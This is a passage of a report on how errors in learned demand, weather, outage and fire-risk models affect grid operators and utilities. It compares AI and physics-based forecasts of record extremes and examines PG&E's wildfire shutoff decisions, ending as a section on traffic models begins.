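During Fern, PJM made the opposite error. It first forecast demand of 148,000 MW for Friday 30 January, above its winter record of 143,700 MW, but by Thursday it had cut the forecast to about 142,000 MW, according to Reuters' *Demand at largest US electric grid hovers near winter record* (2026). PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), reports that demand stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm, so the first forecast was more than 5% too high.

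PJM suggested that the error arose because temperatures were much warmer than forecast and the storm closed buildings. Neither reason shows whether a learned demand model did better or worse than another kind would have. The error is also hard to see in monthly statistics. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average hourly error for January as just 1.73%.

PJM scheduled some gas plants early during Fern. Howland (2026), in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power 'fishing expedition'*, reports that the utility Monongahela Power wants to recoup $145 million and contends that this scheduling may have broken PJM's rules. PJM has asked the regulator to dismiss the complaint. Monitoring Analytics attributes the early scheduling to doubts about supply, including gas deliveries and plants that might not start in the cold. Those doubts would have existed even with a perfect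 demand forecast, so the $145 million does not measure the forecast error.

FERC reported in September 2026 that the grid came through without significant disruption. It partly credited early plant commitments, but also called for better demand forecasts. Transfers of power between regions helped avoid planned blackouts, according to Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*. However, Power Magazine reports that operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts and that NERC's chief executive called Fern "a near-miss event".

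Demand forecasts in Texas also erred in both directions. During Winter Storm Elliott, peak demand exceeded forecasts by 13,000 MW, according to an energy analyst quoted by Utility Dive. During Fern, demand was lower than originally forecast, partly because of increased cloud cover, according to ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

### Learned forecasts in use at ERCOT

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning in two ways, according to its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The other detects unusual market prices. The paper lists further applications as potential uses.

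Errors in the forecasting tool could affect reserves in the same way as errors in ordinary demand forecasts. Suppose the tool predicts that flexible customers will cut their use by 1,000 MW at the evening peak, but they cut it by only 600 MW. The operator then has to find another 400 MW. If the tool has also overestimated the energy left in the batteries, some of the reserve meant to cover the gap may run out early.

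## Can AI weather models forecast record-breaking extremes?

Most of the demand models grid operators used during Winter Storm Elliott were trained on only three years of data. AI weather models are trained on several decades of global weather, but a heat wave can still be hotter than anything in those records. If a model underestimates the heat, the error carries over into demand forecasts and reserves. A similar error in wind speed affects predictions of power outages.

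### How an AI weather model works

A weather forecast usually starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces its analysis by combining a recent short-range forecast with measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). A physics-based model then uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions will change at each point on a grid.

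An AI weather model replaces those equations with a neural network, f. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at a past time, x(t), and predicts the state that followed. Many models learn by minimising the average squared error,

‖f(x(t)) − x(t + 6 hours)‖².

Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that, in use, ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) uses each prediction as input for the next. It takes 60 six-hour steps to produce a 15-day forecast.

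Most of the training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with one consistent physics-based model. ECMWF trained the current ensemble version of AIFS on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on its own more recent analyses. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, and the share that predict an event gives a rough estimate of its probability. AIFS still depends on the physics-based system because it starts each forecast from the analysis made for that system.

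### Who runs these models

At least two major weather services run AI models operationally. ECMWF introduced a version of its AI model, AIFS, that makes a single forecast in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025) and one that makes an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both in May 2026 and runs them alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

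The US weather agency NOAA deployed a single-forecast AI model, an AI ensemble and a combined AI and physics-based ensemble in December 2025. The single-forecast model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Businesses can also get AI forecasts directly from technology companies such as Google, which offers its newest model through its cloud service and uses it in Search and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

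ECMWF is responsible for the digital twins of the Earth in Destination Earth, a European Union programme. The twin for weather extremes has at its core a physics-based model with a grid spacing of about 4 kilometres, compared with about 31 kilometres for the AI model AIFS. AI has a supporting role in the twin, for example in estimating how uncertain its forecasts are.

### The case for doubt

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reran forecasts for 2018 and 2020. For each land location and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records, then looked for later values that broke them. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heat wave can account for many of the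 heat records because it covers many locations and hours.

The researchers compared three AI models that each make a single forecast (GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

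The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. The equations in a physics-based model have no such cap. If the highest training temperature at a location is 38°C, a cap there would cause an error of about 1°C on a 39°C day and 3°C on a 41°C day.

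However, an event that breaks a local record may resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

### Why an average hides extremes

Three studies from October 2026 question whether Zhang and colleagues' results show a failure to extrapolate. One objection is that a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that tomorrow's high will be 42°C and a 75% chance that it will be 36°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.5°C. If the record is 40°C, this forecast doesn't show that a new record is possible, even if the model estimated both probabilities correctly.

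HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would predict something close to 36°C or 42°C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging also makes physics-based forecasts less extreme. When heat records occurred, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time.

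Another objection concerns the choice of cases. Suppose the best possible average forecast for a set of days is 36°C, and actual temperatures vary around it with a standard deviation of 2°C. The forecast is right on average, but it looks poor if we keep only the hottest days:

| Days included | Average actual temperature | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0°C | 0°C |
| Above 40°C | 40.7°C | 4.7°C too cool |
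| Above 41°C | 41.6°C | 5.6°C too cool |
| Above 42°C | 42.6°C | 6.6°C too cool |

This forecaster's error grows steadily with the threshold, much as the AI models' error did, even though its predictions have no cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that growing underprediction alone is not evidence of a failure to extrapolate. A forecaster who predicted 41°C every day would do well on the record days and be badly wrong on most others.

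Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests. In one, they counted both missed records and false alarms, and adjusted each model's forecasts up or down to see how reducing one type of error affected the other. HRES still did better. The objection therefore explains the pattern of errors but not the whole result.

### When the cost of a miss changes the ranking

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the ranking of forecast models depends on the score used to evaluate them. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on record-breaking extremes in 2022, at lead times of 1 to 10 days, and judged all four against ECMWF's analyses.

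When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. They then used a score that also counts false alarms and penalises them three times as heavily as misses of the same size. On this score, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. In a third test, they corrected each model's forecasts statistically so that the score measured only how much information the forecasts contained. HRES no longer had a consistent lead.

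Their counts show why. These are the results for every 100 records that occurred, calculated from their published rates:

| Record | Model | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Heat | Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Wind | HRES | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 9 | 91 | 19 |
| Wind | Aurora | 10 | 90 | 6 |

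Suppose an operator pays 1 to protect against each forecast heat record and loses 10 for each record the forecast misses. The total cost per 100 records is about 620 with HRES and about 770 with Aurora. If a miss costs only 3, Aurora is cheaper, at about 260 compared with about 290 for HRES.

Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain broadly similar information about extremes and differ mainly in how often they predict them. An operator using an AI model that rarely predicts records can partly correct for this by acting at a lower forecast temperature.

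### Forecasts that give probabilities

Probabilistic AI models avoid the averaging problem because they learn to produce a range of possible outcomes. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhang and his co-author Engelke suspected these models would also struggle to extrapolate. The October results for heat mostly suggest otherwise.

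Wessel and colleagues compared two Google ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts for land areas in 2022, with lead times of 12 hours to 5 days, and the same 1979–2017 baseline as Zhang and colleagues. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue raw output.

One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 otherwise. The score includes every case, so it penalises both misses and false alarms.

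| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles' probabilities were also more reliable. Heat records occurred about as often as the AI ensembles predicted, but 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble predicted. The statistically corrected ensemble overshot, with records occurring 28% less often than it predicted. Even so, the correction prevented most of the complete misses, so an operator who already has physics-based forecasts could gain a lot without switching to an AI model.

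Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score measures errors only in the part of the forecast beyond the old record, and it includes days when no record occurred. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

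The AI ensembles' advantage on heat seemed to grow for more extreme records. Two days ahead, it reached 55–62% for temperatures that beat the old record by at least twice the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly maximum. But only 28 cases were that hot, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Much of the AI ensembles' gain came from avoiding these false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones by a standard score that covers the whole forecast range. The gain is real for an operator who loses money on each false alarm, but it is weak evidence that the AI ensembles predict the hottest days better.

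### Which data count as the truth

No dataset gives the exact temperature everywhere, so researchers usually check forecasts against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

The choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. When they measured errors against ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold two days ahead. When they used ECMWF's operational analyses instead, HRES had the smallest errors. AI models tend to do best against the dataset they were trained on, and HRES starts from the operational analyses.

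The probabilistic results also depend on the time of day and the reference data. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores than WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 for heat records at midnight Greenwich time, but not at noon. When scored against the operational analyses, the three ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues started from ERA5 data generally lost their advantage for temperatures just above the old record.

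Weather stations provide a more direct check, although both datasets also use station measurements. Wessel and colleagues found that, at 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, while WeatherGen reduced it by 7% and 16%. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Power lines and substations also experience local weather, so their operators should expect more misses than in the gridded results.

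The evidence now contradicts the general claim that AI models can't forecast heat beyond the local record. The size of their advantage over physics-based models is less certain, because both probabilistic studies cover the same year and their results depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues show that any limits on extrapolation did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones, but they do not rule out such limits.

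### Wind, cyclones and missing gusts

Wind is harder to forecast than heat because a storm's strongest winds can occupy a narrow band that a coarse grid smooths out. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests of two-day forecasts, three AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one by 16–19% for record wind, but a small version of Google's GenCast was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts, two of those three lost their advantage for the most extreme winds. The tests used a grid spacing of 1.5°, up to about 170 kilometres, so the results are little guide to the wind at a particular pylon.

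The single-forecast models struggle more consistently with extreme winds. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only the wind records that occurred, HRES had lower errors whichever dataset they used. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern hemisphere midlatitude cyclone intensity biases in machine learning weather prediction models*, tracked more than 1,000 storms outside the tropics in seven AI models. The AI models predicted the storms' paths about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, but all seven underestimated peak winds, even at short lead times. The physics-based model had no such bias.

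*Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) reports the same pattern in AIFS forecasts of two damaging European storms, Amy and Éowyn. AIFS captured the storms' paths and overall structure but underestimated their strongest winds. Probabilistic training reduced this error but did not eliminate it. AIFS also does not forecast gusts, the short bursts of wind that often cause damage, and it gives conditions only every six hours. The observations may also understate Amy's peak winds, because the storm disabled a Scottish weather station.

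AI models often predict a tropical cyclone's path better than its intensity. NOAA's single-forecast AI model predicted paths better than its physics-based counterpart but was worse at predicting intensity. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that AIFS underestimated maximum wind speeds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. The force of wind on a structure rises roughly with the square of its speed, so a forecast of 71 knots for a 100-knot wind implies only about half the true force. A correction model trained on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 reduced the average bias to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened rapidly, it cut the typical error from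 about 70 knots to 23, but still underestimated some peaks. Much of the error is therefore predictable, at least when there are enough past storms to learn from.

### What an operator should ask

Before relying on an AI forecast in extreme weather, an operator should ask:

- Does it predict the quantity that matters? AIFS wind speeds cannot replace gust forecasts when a utility is deciding whether to shut off power. For solar output, the operator should check cloud cover. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that the model predicts completely clear and completely overcast skies too rarely.
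- Does it give the probability of crossing the operator's own threshold, and how often have such forecasts come true? A wide range of outcomes is not enough. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the ensemble's range is too wide on average for several variables, which can make rare events look more likely than they are.
- How many extremes did it miss at nearby weather stations, and how many false alarms did it give? The operator can put its own costs on both, as in the comparison of HRES and Aurora.
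- Do the test results apply to the version in use? The October studies tested neither AIFS nor WeatherNext 3, and ECMWF has since made the grid of its physics-based ensemble finer. ECMWF (2026) also provisionally planned a third version of AIFS for the last quarter of the year.
- Has anything changed in the data from which the forecast starts? When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with analyses from its upgraded physics-based system, temperature errors rose by up to 20%, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Further training on the new analyses removed the problem, apart from a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

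Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. If the two disagree about an approaching extreme and a miss would do far more harm than needless protection, the operator should usually prepare for the more severe forecast.

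## What do forecast errors cost when utilities send repair crews or shut off power?

A utility that expects a damaging storm has to position repair crews before it arrives. If strong winds are likely while the vegetation is dry, the utility may also shut off power so that its lines cannot start a fire. Both decisions depend on a weather forecast and on a second model that uses the forecast and records of past outages to estimate damage.

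### When to call for repair crews

Before large storms, utilities borrow crews from one another, which can cost a large utility tens of millions of dollars a day. A late request costs no more per crew because utilities agree on rates in advance, but other utilities may already have taken the crews. Calling early gets a utility more crews, but it then has to place them using a less accurate forecast.

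Golkar and colleagues measured this tradeoff by replaying US storms with past forecasts from GraphCast and FourCastNet, another AI weather model. A model built from decision trees used these forecasts and land-surface data to predict the probability of an outage in each of 2,491 counties for every six-hour period. An outage counted if it affected at least 5% of a county's homes and lasted at least 24 hours. The researchers trained the model on data from 2022, tuned and calibrated it on 2023, and tested it on 2024.

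In the replay, crews go to the 10% of counties with the highest predicted probability of an outage. The score is the share of the outage burden that falls in those counties, where the burden is the sum of each county's fraction of homes without power. A small county therefore counts as much as a large one if the same fraction of homes is affected. These are the scores for the tenth of six-hour periods with the heaviest burden:

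| Lead time | All requested crews | 80% of crews | 60% of crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.356 | 0.308 | 0.258 |
| 48 hours | 0.327 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| 72 hours | 0.316 | 0.279 | 0.241 |
| 120 hours | 0.238 | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Perfect foresight would score 0.893, and ranking counties by their past outage rates scores about 0.19. Even with the one-day forecast, most crews therefore go to the wrong places.

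The score falls by 0.079 between three and five days (95% interval 0.036 to 0.120). It falls by 0.040 between one and three days, but the interval for that drop includes zero. However, these figures include some outages that began before the utility would have placed its crews. When Golkar and colleagues counted only counties within 24 hours of the start of an outage, the score fell from 0.506 at one day to 0.431 at three, and the interval for that drop excluded zero.

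Suppose a utility asks for 100 crews. If it calls three days ahead and gets them all, it captures 0.316 of the burden. If it waits until the day before and gets only 80, it captures 0.308, despite the better forecast. Waiting breaks even at about 83 crews, so a utility that expects fewer than that should call early.

The 95% interval for the break-even point runs from 63 to 100 crews. If the break-even point is 63, waiting would be worthwhile even with a third of the crews gone, but if it is 100, waiting would gain nothing even with every crew still available. The calculation assumes that any missing crews would have gone to the lowest-ranked of the chosen counties, which makes waiting look better.

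Golkar and colleagues also roughly estimated the savings from choosing where to place crews three days ahead instead of five. In the periods they scored, the counties chosen three days ahead had 72.5 million more customer-hours of outage than those chosen five days ahead. If having crews nearby shortens outages by 25% and each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs $1,000, choosing three days ahead would save $21.7 million. The data don't measure how much sooner power would return, and plausible assumptions give savings from $4.3 million to $217 million.

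The study replayed past storms, and no utility moved a crew because of its forecasts. The results therefore measure how well the forecasts identified the affected counties, but not whether repairs finished sooner. The scored periods also came from only 18 storm weeks in one year.

### Why better skill did not clearly help

The land-surface data improved forecast skill by 17.5% at 24 hours and raised the captured burden by 0.028 on average (95% interval −0.003 to 0.069). The data may help, but 18 storm weeks are too few to tell. The effect also varied by county, with crew placement improving in 748 counties and getting worse in 1,056.

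Much of the added information is about where trees grow, which hardly changes between storms. Tree cover accounted for 25% of the inputs' total influence on the model's predictions. It helps the model identify which counties often lose power, but not which of them the next storm will hit.

The forecasts also did not include gusts. In tests using only wind data, replacing forecast winds with a later reconstruction of the actual winds improved skill by about 15%. Adding reconstructed gusts improved it by about a third, whether the other winds were forecast or reconstructed. A real gust forecast would help less because it would have its own errors.

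### When future information leaks into a test

A test can make a forecasting model look better than it is if the inputs include information that would not have been available when the forecast was due. Suppose a model has to predict on Monday which counties will lose power on Saturday. One input is the rain from the previous three days, because trees fall more easily in wet soil. If an engineer matches weather and outage records by date, Saturday's outages are paired with rain from Wednesday through Friday, which has not fallen yet on Monday.

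Golkar and colleagues built a version with this mistake to measure its effect. The leak raised the skill of the land-surface data by 71% at 24 hours and 111% at 120 hours, relative to the correct score. They report the inflation as 42% to 53% because they measure it as a share of the inflated score.

Because of the leak, the land-surface data alone also appeared to predict outages better than the weather forecasts did at 120 hours, scoring 0.078 against 0.063. After correction, they scored 0.037, below the 0.047 from past outage rates.

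An engineer can look for such leaks without training a model by comparing each input's value on the target date with its value when the forecast was issued. For three-day rainfall, the correlation between the two falls from 0.78 at 24 hours to 0.05 at 120 hours, so using the target-date value by mistake would add a lot of new information. For soil moisture, the correlation is still 0.93 at 120 hours. Golkar and colleagues do not claim to have found this leak in any published outage model.

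### Prediction intervals that failed in hurricanes

A utility also needs to know how severe the outages could be. Golkar and colleagues calculated 90% prediction intervals for severity, which are ranges meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. They used conformal prediction, which starts with a rough range and measures how far actual outcomes in a calibration year fell outside it. The method then adjusts the range until its coverage, the share of true values inside it, would have been 90% in that year. It is reliable only if future events resemble those in the calibration year.

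In 2024, the forecast intervals contained 86.1% of outcomes overall, close to the intended 90%, but only 47.6% for tropical cyclones. The 2023 calibration data included 448 tropical cyclone cases, each covering one county for six hours, while 2024 had 1,783, including cases from Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton. A utility that checked only the overall figure would have overestimated the intervals' reliability most during the hurricanes.

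Calibrating each type of hazard separately raised coverage for tropical cyclones to 0.792 and made the intervals 11% wider on average. But the hazard labels came from storm reports written after the events, so a utility would need a way to assign them from the forecast before it could use this method.

A single utility has even fewer severe storms to learn from. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves northern and central California, has about 70 unplanned sustained outages on a calm day, according to its presentation on outage forecasting (PG&E, 2026). A single event causes more than 1,000 about once a year and more than 2,000 about once a decade.

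### How PG&E estimates fire risk

PG&E also uses an outage model to decide when to shut off power to prevent wildfires. As PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026) explains, the company first calculates

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition given an outage).

It then multiplies the result by its Fire Potential Index, an estimate of the probability that a fire would become large or catastrophic. Machine-learning models supply all three factors for every hour and every 0.7-square-kilometre map cell.

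The outage model scores 0.72 overall and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation on a common measure of ranking. A score of 0.72 means that, for a random pair of cases, one with an outage and one without, the model gives the outage case a higher probability 72% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The measure ignores the size of the probabilities, so a model could score well even if all of them were much too low.

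Few outages start fires, which makes the second factor hard to learn. PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes a separate model that uses the same multiplication to plan long-term work. The model's data contain 134,241 outages and 5,061 ignitions, or 3.8%. The rate ranges by cause from 0.13% for leaking transformers to 34% for capacitor banks. Power lines blown into each other caused 938 outages and 39 ignitions. With so few ignitions, chance alone gives the estimated rate for that cause a standard error of about 16% of its value.

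### How small errors become a missed shutoff

If the outage and ignition probabilities are both 20% too low, their product is 36% too low (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). If the Fire Potential Index is also 20% too low, the final score is about 49% too low.

PG&E considers a shutoff when this score exceeds 6 on PG&E's scale, according to the *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026). Suppose the correct score is 9. If one factor were 20% too low, the score would be 7.2, which is still above the threshold. If two factors were each 20% too low, the score would be 5.8, and this test would no longer support a shutoff.

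All three models use wind speed, so their errors may well point in the same direction. A forecast that underestimates the wind can lower every factor at once. *Benefits of using machine learning and probabilistic forecasting* (Siuta, 2024) reports that weather models have systematic errors in complex terrain. Southern California Edison (SCE), another utility, uses machine learning and its weather stations to correct them.

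A constant error is less dangerous than one that affects the next forecast but not the past data, such as an underestimate of an unusual windstorm. PG&E sets its threshold by running the models through more than 30 years of past weather and comparing the results with historical fires. If the scores had always been 36% too low, the past fires would have low scores too, and PG&E would probably choose a lower threshold.

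Even when the score is low, PG&E can consider a shutoff if fire simulations predict fast-spreading, intense fires, or if inspectors have found hazardous trees or equipment that crews have not yet fixed. However, it normally applies these tests only if minimum conditions are met, including sustained winds above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30%. If PG&E relied on the forecast alone, a prediction of 18 miles per hour when the true wind will be 22 could rule out a shutoff before the utility applied any other test.

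### The cost of each mistake

An unnecessary shutoff can leave people without medical equipment, communications or refrigeration. One of PG&E's shutoffs in 2019 affected nearly a million customers. A missed shutoff can lead to a wildfire that kills people and destroys homes, followed by years of litigation. PG&E reports in a US securities filing that people suing it over wildfires blame, among other things, its failure to shut off power lines.

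Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold is so low because a catastrophic fire would cost far more than a shutoff. If a shutoff costs $5 million and a catastrophic fire would cost $10 billion, the utility should shut off power whenever the probability of such a fire exceeds 0.05%. Suppose the true probability is 0.07%, but the model's estimate is 36% too low, at about 0.045%. The utility then leaves the power on and faces an expected fire loss of $7 million. Its expected regret is $2 million, the difference between that loss and the cost of the shutoff.

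In this example, shutting off the power is the right decision even though it would take about 1,400 such shutoffs to prevent one catastrophic fire. Most correct shutoffs will therefore look unnecessary afterwards.

### The people between the model and the shutoff

At PG&E, a lead meteorologist compares the company's forecasts with outside models, government warnings, weather stations and field reports. The meteorologist then briefs the Officer-in-Charge, who decides whether to shut off power. From 12 hours before the planned shutoff, the team relies increasingly on live observations. Before a shutoff on 17 May 2026, these included reports that several fires had already started, according to PG&E (2026).

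PG&E also uses a tool that compares the likely harm from a fire with the harm from the shutoff. The tool simulates only eight hours of a fire, so it can greatly understate the danger. The meteorologist may therefore recommend a shutoff even when the comparison favours leaving the power on, so the tool can't be relied on to prevent unnecessary shutoffs.

PG&E's shutoff of 15 July 2026 followed a forecast that worsened quickly on 13 July, too late for the company to give emergency services and other public agencies the required 48 to 72 hours' notice. Winds from the sea usually bring enough moisture to prevent dangerous fire conditions, but this time they were forecast to be strong and dry. PG&E warned 7,790 customers that they might lose power, then cancelled the shutoff for 2,618 of them. It cut off 5,186 customers, including 16 who had received no warning.

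Unlike the crew study, this is a record of real operation, but it does not show how much the models influenced the decision. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports* uses such records to train a model that imitates utilities' shutoff decisions, and argues that these decisions often lack transparency and consistency.

### What inspections can prove

Before restoring power, crews inspect the lines for damage and for hazards such as a branch caught in the wires. A broken line is strong evidence that the line would have failed with the power on, weaker evidence that the failure would have started a fire, and even weaker evidence that the fire would have become catastrophic.

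In August 2023, inspectors found one damaged line after a shutoff that affected 3,900 customers. PG&E simulated a fire there and estimated that it could have burned 4,700 acres in an area with 86 buildings (*Why We Do PSPS*, 2023). For the simulation, PG&E assumed that a fire started and nobody fought it. Scott Strenfel, who leads PG&E's meteorology team, acknowledged that "we don't know for a fact that this would have caused an ignition."

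After one of the 2019 shutoffs, inspectors found more than 400 cases of damage or hazards. PG&E simulated a fire at every site, and the simulated fires burned more than 3 million acres. If each case had caused an outage, and outages had started fires at the average rate in PG&E's planning data, there would have been about 15 fires. The rate would probably be higher in dry, windy weather, but simulating a fire at every site still overstates the expected benefit of the shutoff.

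Inspectors found no damage or hazards after the July 2026 shutoff, even though nearby weather stations recorded gusts of up to 55 miles per hour. The shutoff may still have been warranted. A branch that would have caused sparks on a live wire might touch a dead one and fall away without leaving a trace. A small risk that never materialised could also have justified the shutoff.

Shutoffs also affect the data available for training, since a line without power cannot start a fire. PG&E's fast-acting safety settings create a similar problem. They cut power within a tenth of a second of a fault, which increases outages but reduces ignitions. PG&E estimated the settings' effect from a 2021 trial on 160 circuits and removed that effect from its planning model's training data.

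### What the Los Angeles fires revealed about risk models

In January 2025, the Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures in Los Angeles County. Gusts reached 70 to 80 miles per hour, and a few came close to 100. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety then asked the state's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board whether utilities' risk models adequately considered such extremes.

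The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) examines how PG&E, SCE and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) estimate the consequences of a fire. It does not cover the probability that one will start, so it does not test PG&E's outage and ignition models. The paper is a staff draft from May that Energy Safety's website now lists as approved.

The Board made no recommendations for the models used in shutoff decisions. It reasoned that these models use current data and forecasts, that experts check the results, and that the size of an extreme may not matter once a score has passed the threshold. The last reason is fair if the forecast captures the extreme, but not if the forecast underestimates the wind and keeps the score below the threshold. AI models have been particularly poor at forecasting record winds.

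The Board was more critical of the planning models, which help utilities decide where to bury lines or replace equipment. These models simulate fires on selected past days. PG&E uses 571 days from 2003 to 2022, and SDG&E uses 125 from 2013 to 2021. SCE uses between 29 and 464 days from 1980 to 2021 for each part of its territory. Past days give realistic combinations of wind and dryness, but they leave out possible extremes that have not happened yet.

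The fire simulations are also less reliable in strong winds. Their main equations come from laboratory experiments with winds below 12 miles per hour, equivalent to about 30 miles per hour in the field. The equations do not explicitly include wind-blown embers, which spread much of the destruction in Los Angeles.

SDG&E told the Board that including more extreme scenarios would probably change its average risk estimates very little. SCE acknowledged that past fires may not show how severe rare events can be, and is developing an additional model to estimate the probability of such events. PG&E reported a "poor correlation" between fire simulations and the number of buildings destroyed in real fires, and now uses the simulations as only one of several inputs.

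SDG&E's answer may not hold for every circuit. Suppose a fire from circuit A would destroy 10 buildings on each of 100 simulated days, while a fire from circuit B would destroy 5 on 99 of those days and 400 on the other. The averages are 10 and 8.95, so A appears riskier. If the utility adds one more day on which B would destroy 400 buildings and A would again destroy 10, B's average rises to about 12.8 and B appears riskier. The Board recommends that utilities compare rankings based on averages with rankings based on the worst outcomes, which would show how often the two differ.

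It also recommends that utilities test alternatives to the fire-spread models and that Energy Safety be cautious about treating estimated losses as exact. Even with updated vegetation data, predictions of a fire's speed were off by 37% on average, yet some utilities reported risk to as many as 15 decimal places.

The only public comment on the draft came from Technosylva, the company that supplies the fire simulations. It said its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well and cited a study of their performance in high winds. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board pointed out that the study counted any wind above 18.6 miles per hour as high. Technosylva also argued that an error of about 35% in a fire's speed is a reasonable standard. The Board's staff accepted that this may be good enough during an emergency, when experts can correct the result, but not for deciding where to spend money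 years ahead.

According to slides from the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025), Energy Safety has accepted some of the Board's earlier advice. It agreed that relying too heavily on one fire-spread model is a problem, but it suggested a joint validation project before requiring each utility to compare at least three models. It is still studying how utilities should report the uncertainty in their results.

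## How do errors in learned traffic models affect signals, routes and airspace?

A road operator can correct a bad decision sooner than a utility can move a repair crew, because traffic signals can change every few seconds. But drivers react to what the operator does, and their reactions can reduce the effects of an error or make them worse.

### From road sensors to a green light

Detectors in or above the road count vehicles and measure their speed. A forecasting model uses the latest readings to predict traffic over the next few minutes or hours, and the operator uses the forecast to time signals, recommend a diversion or lower a speed limit.

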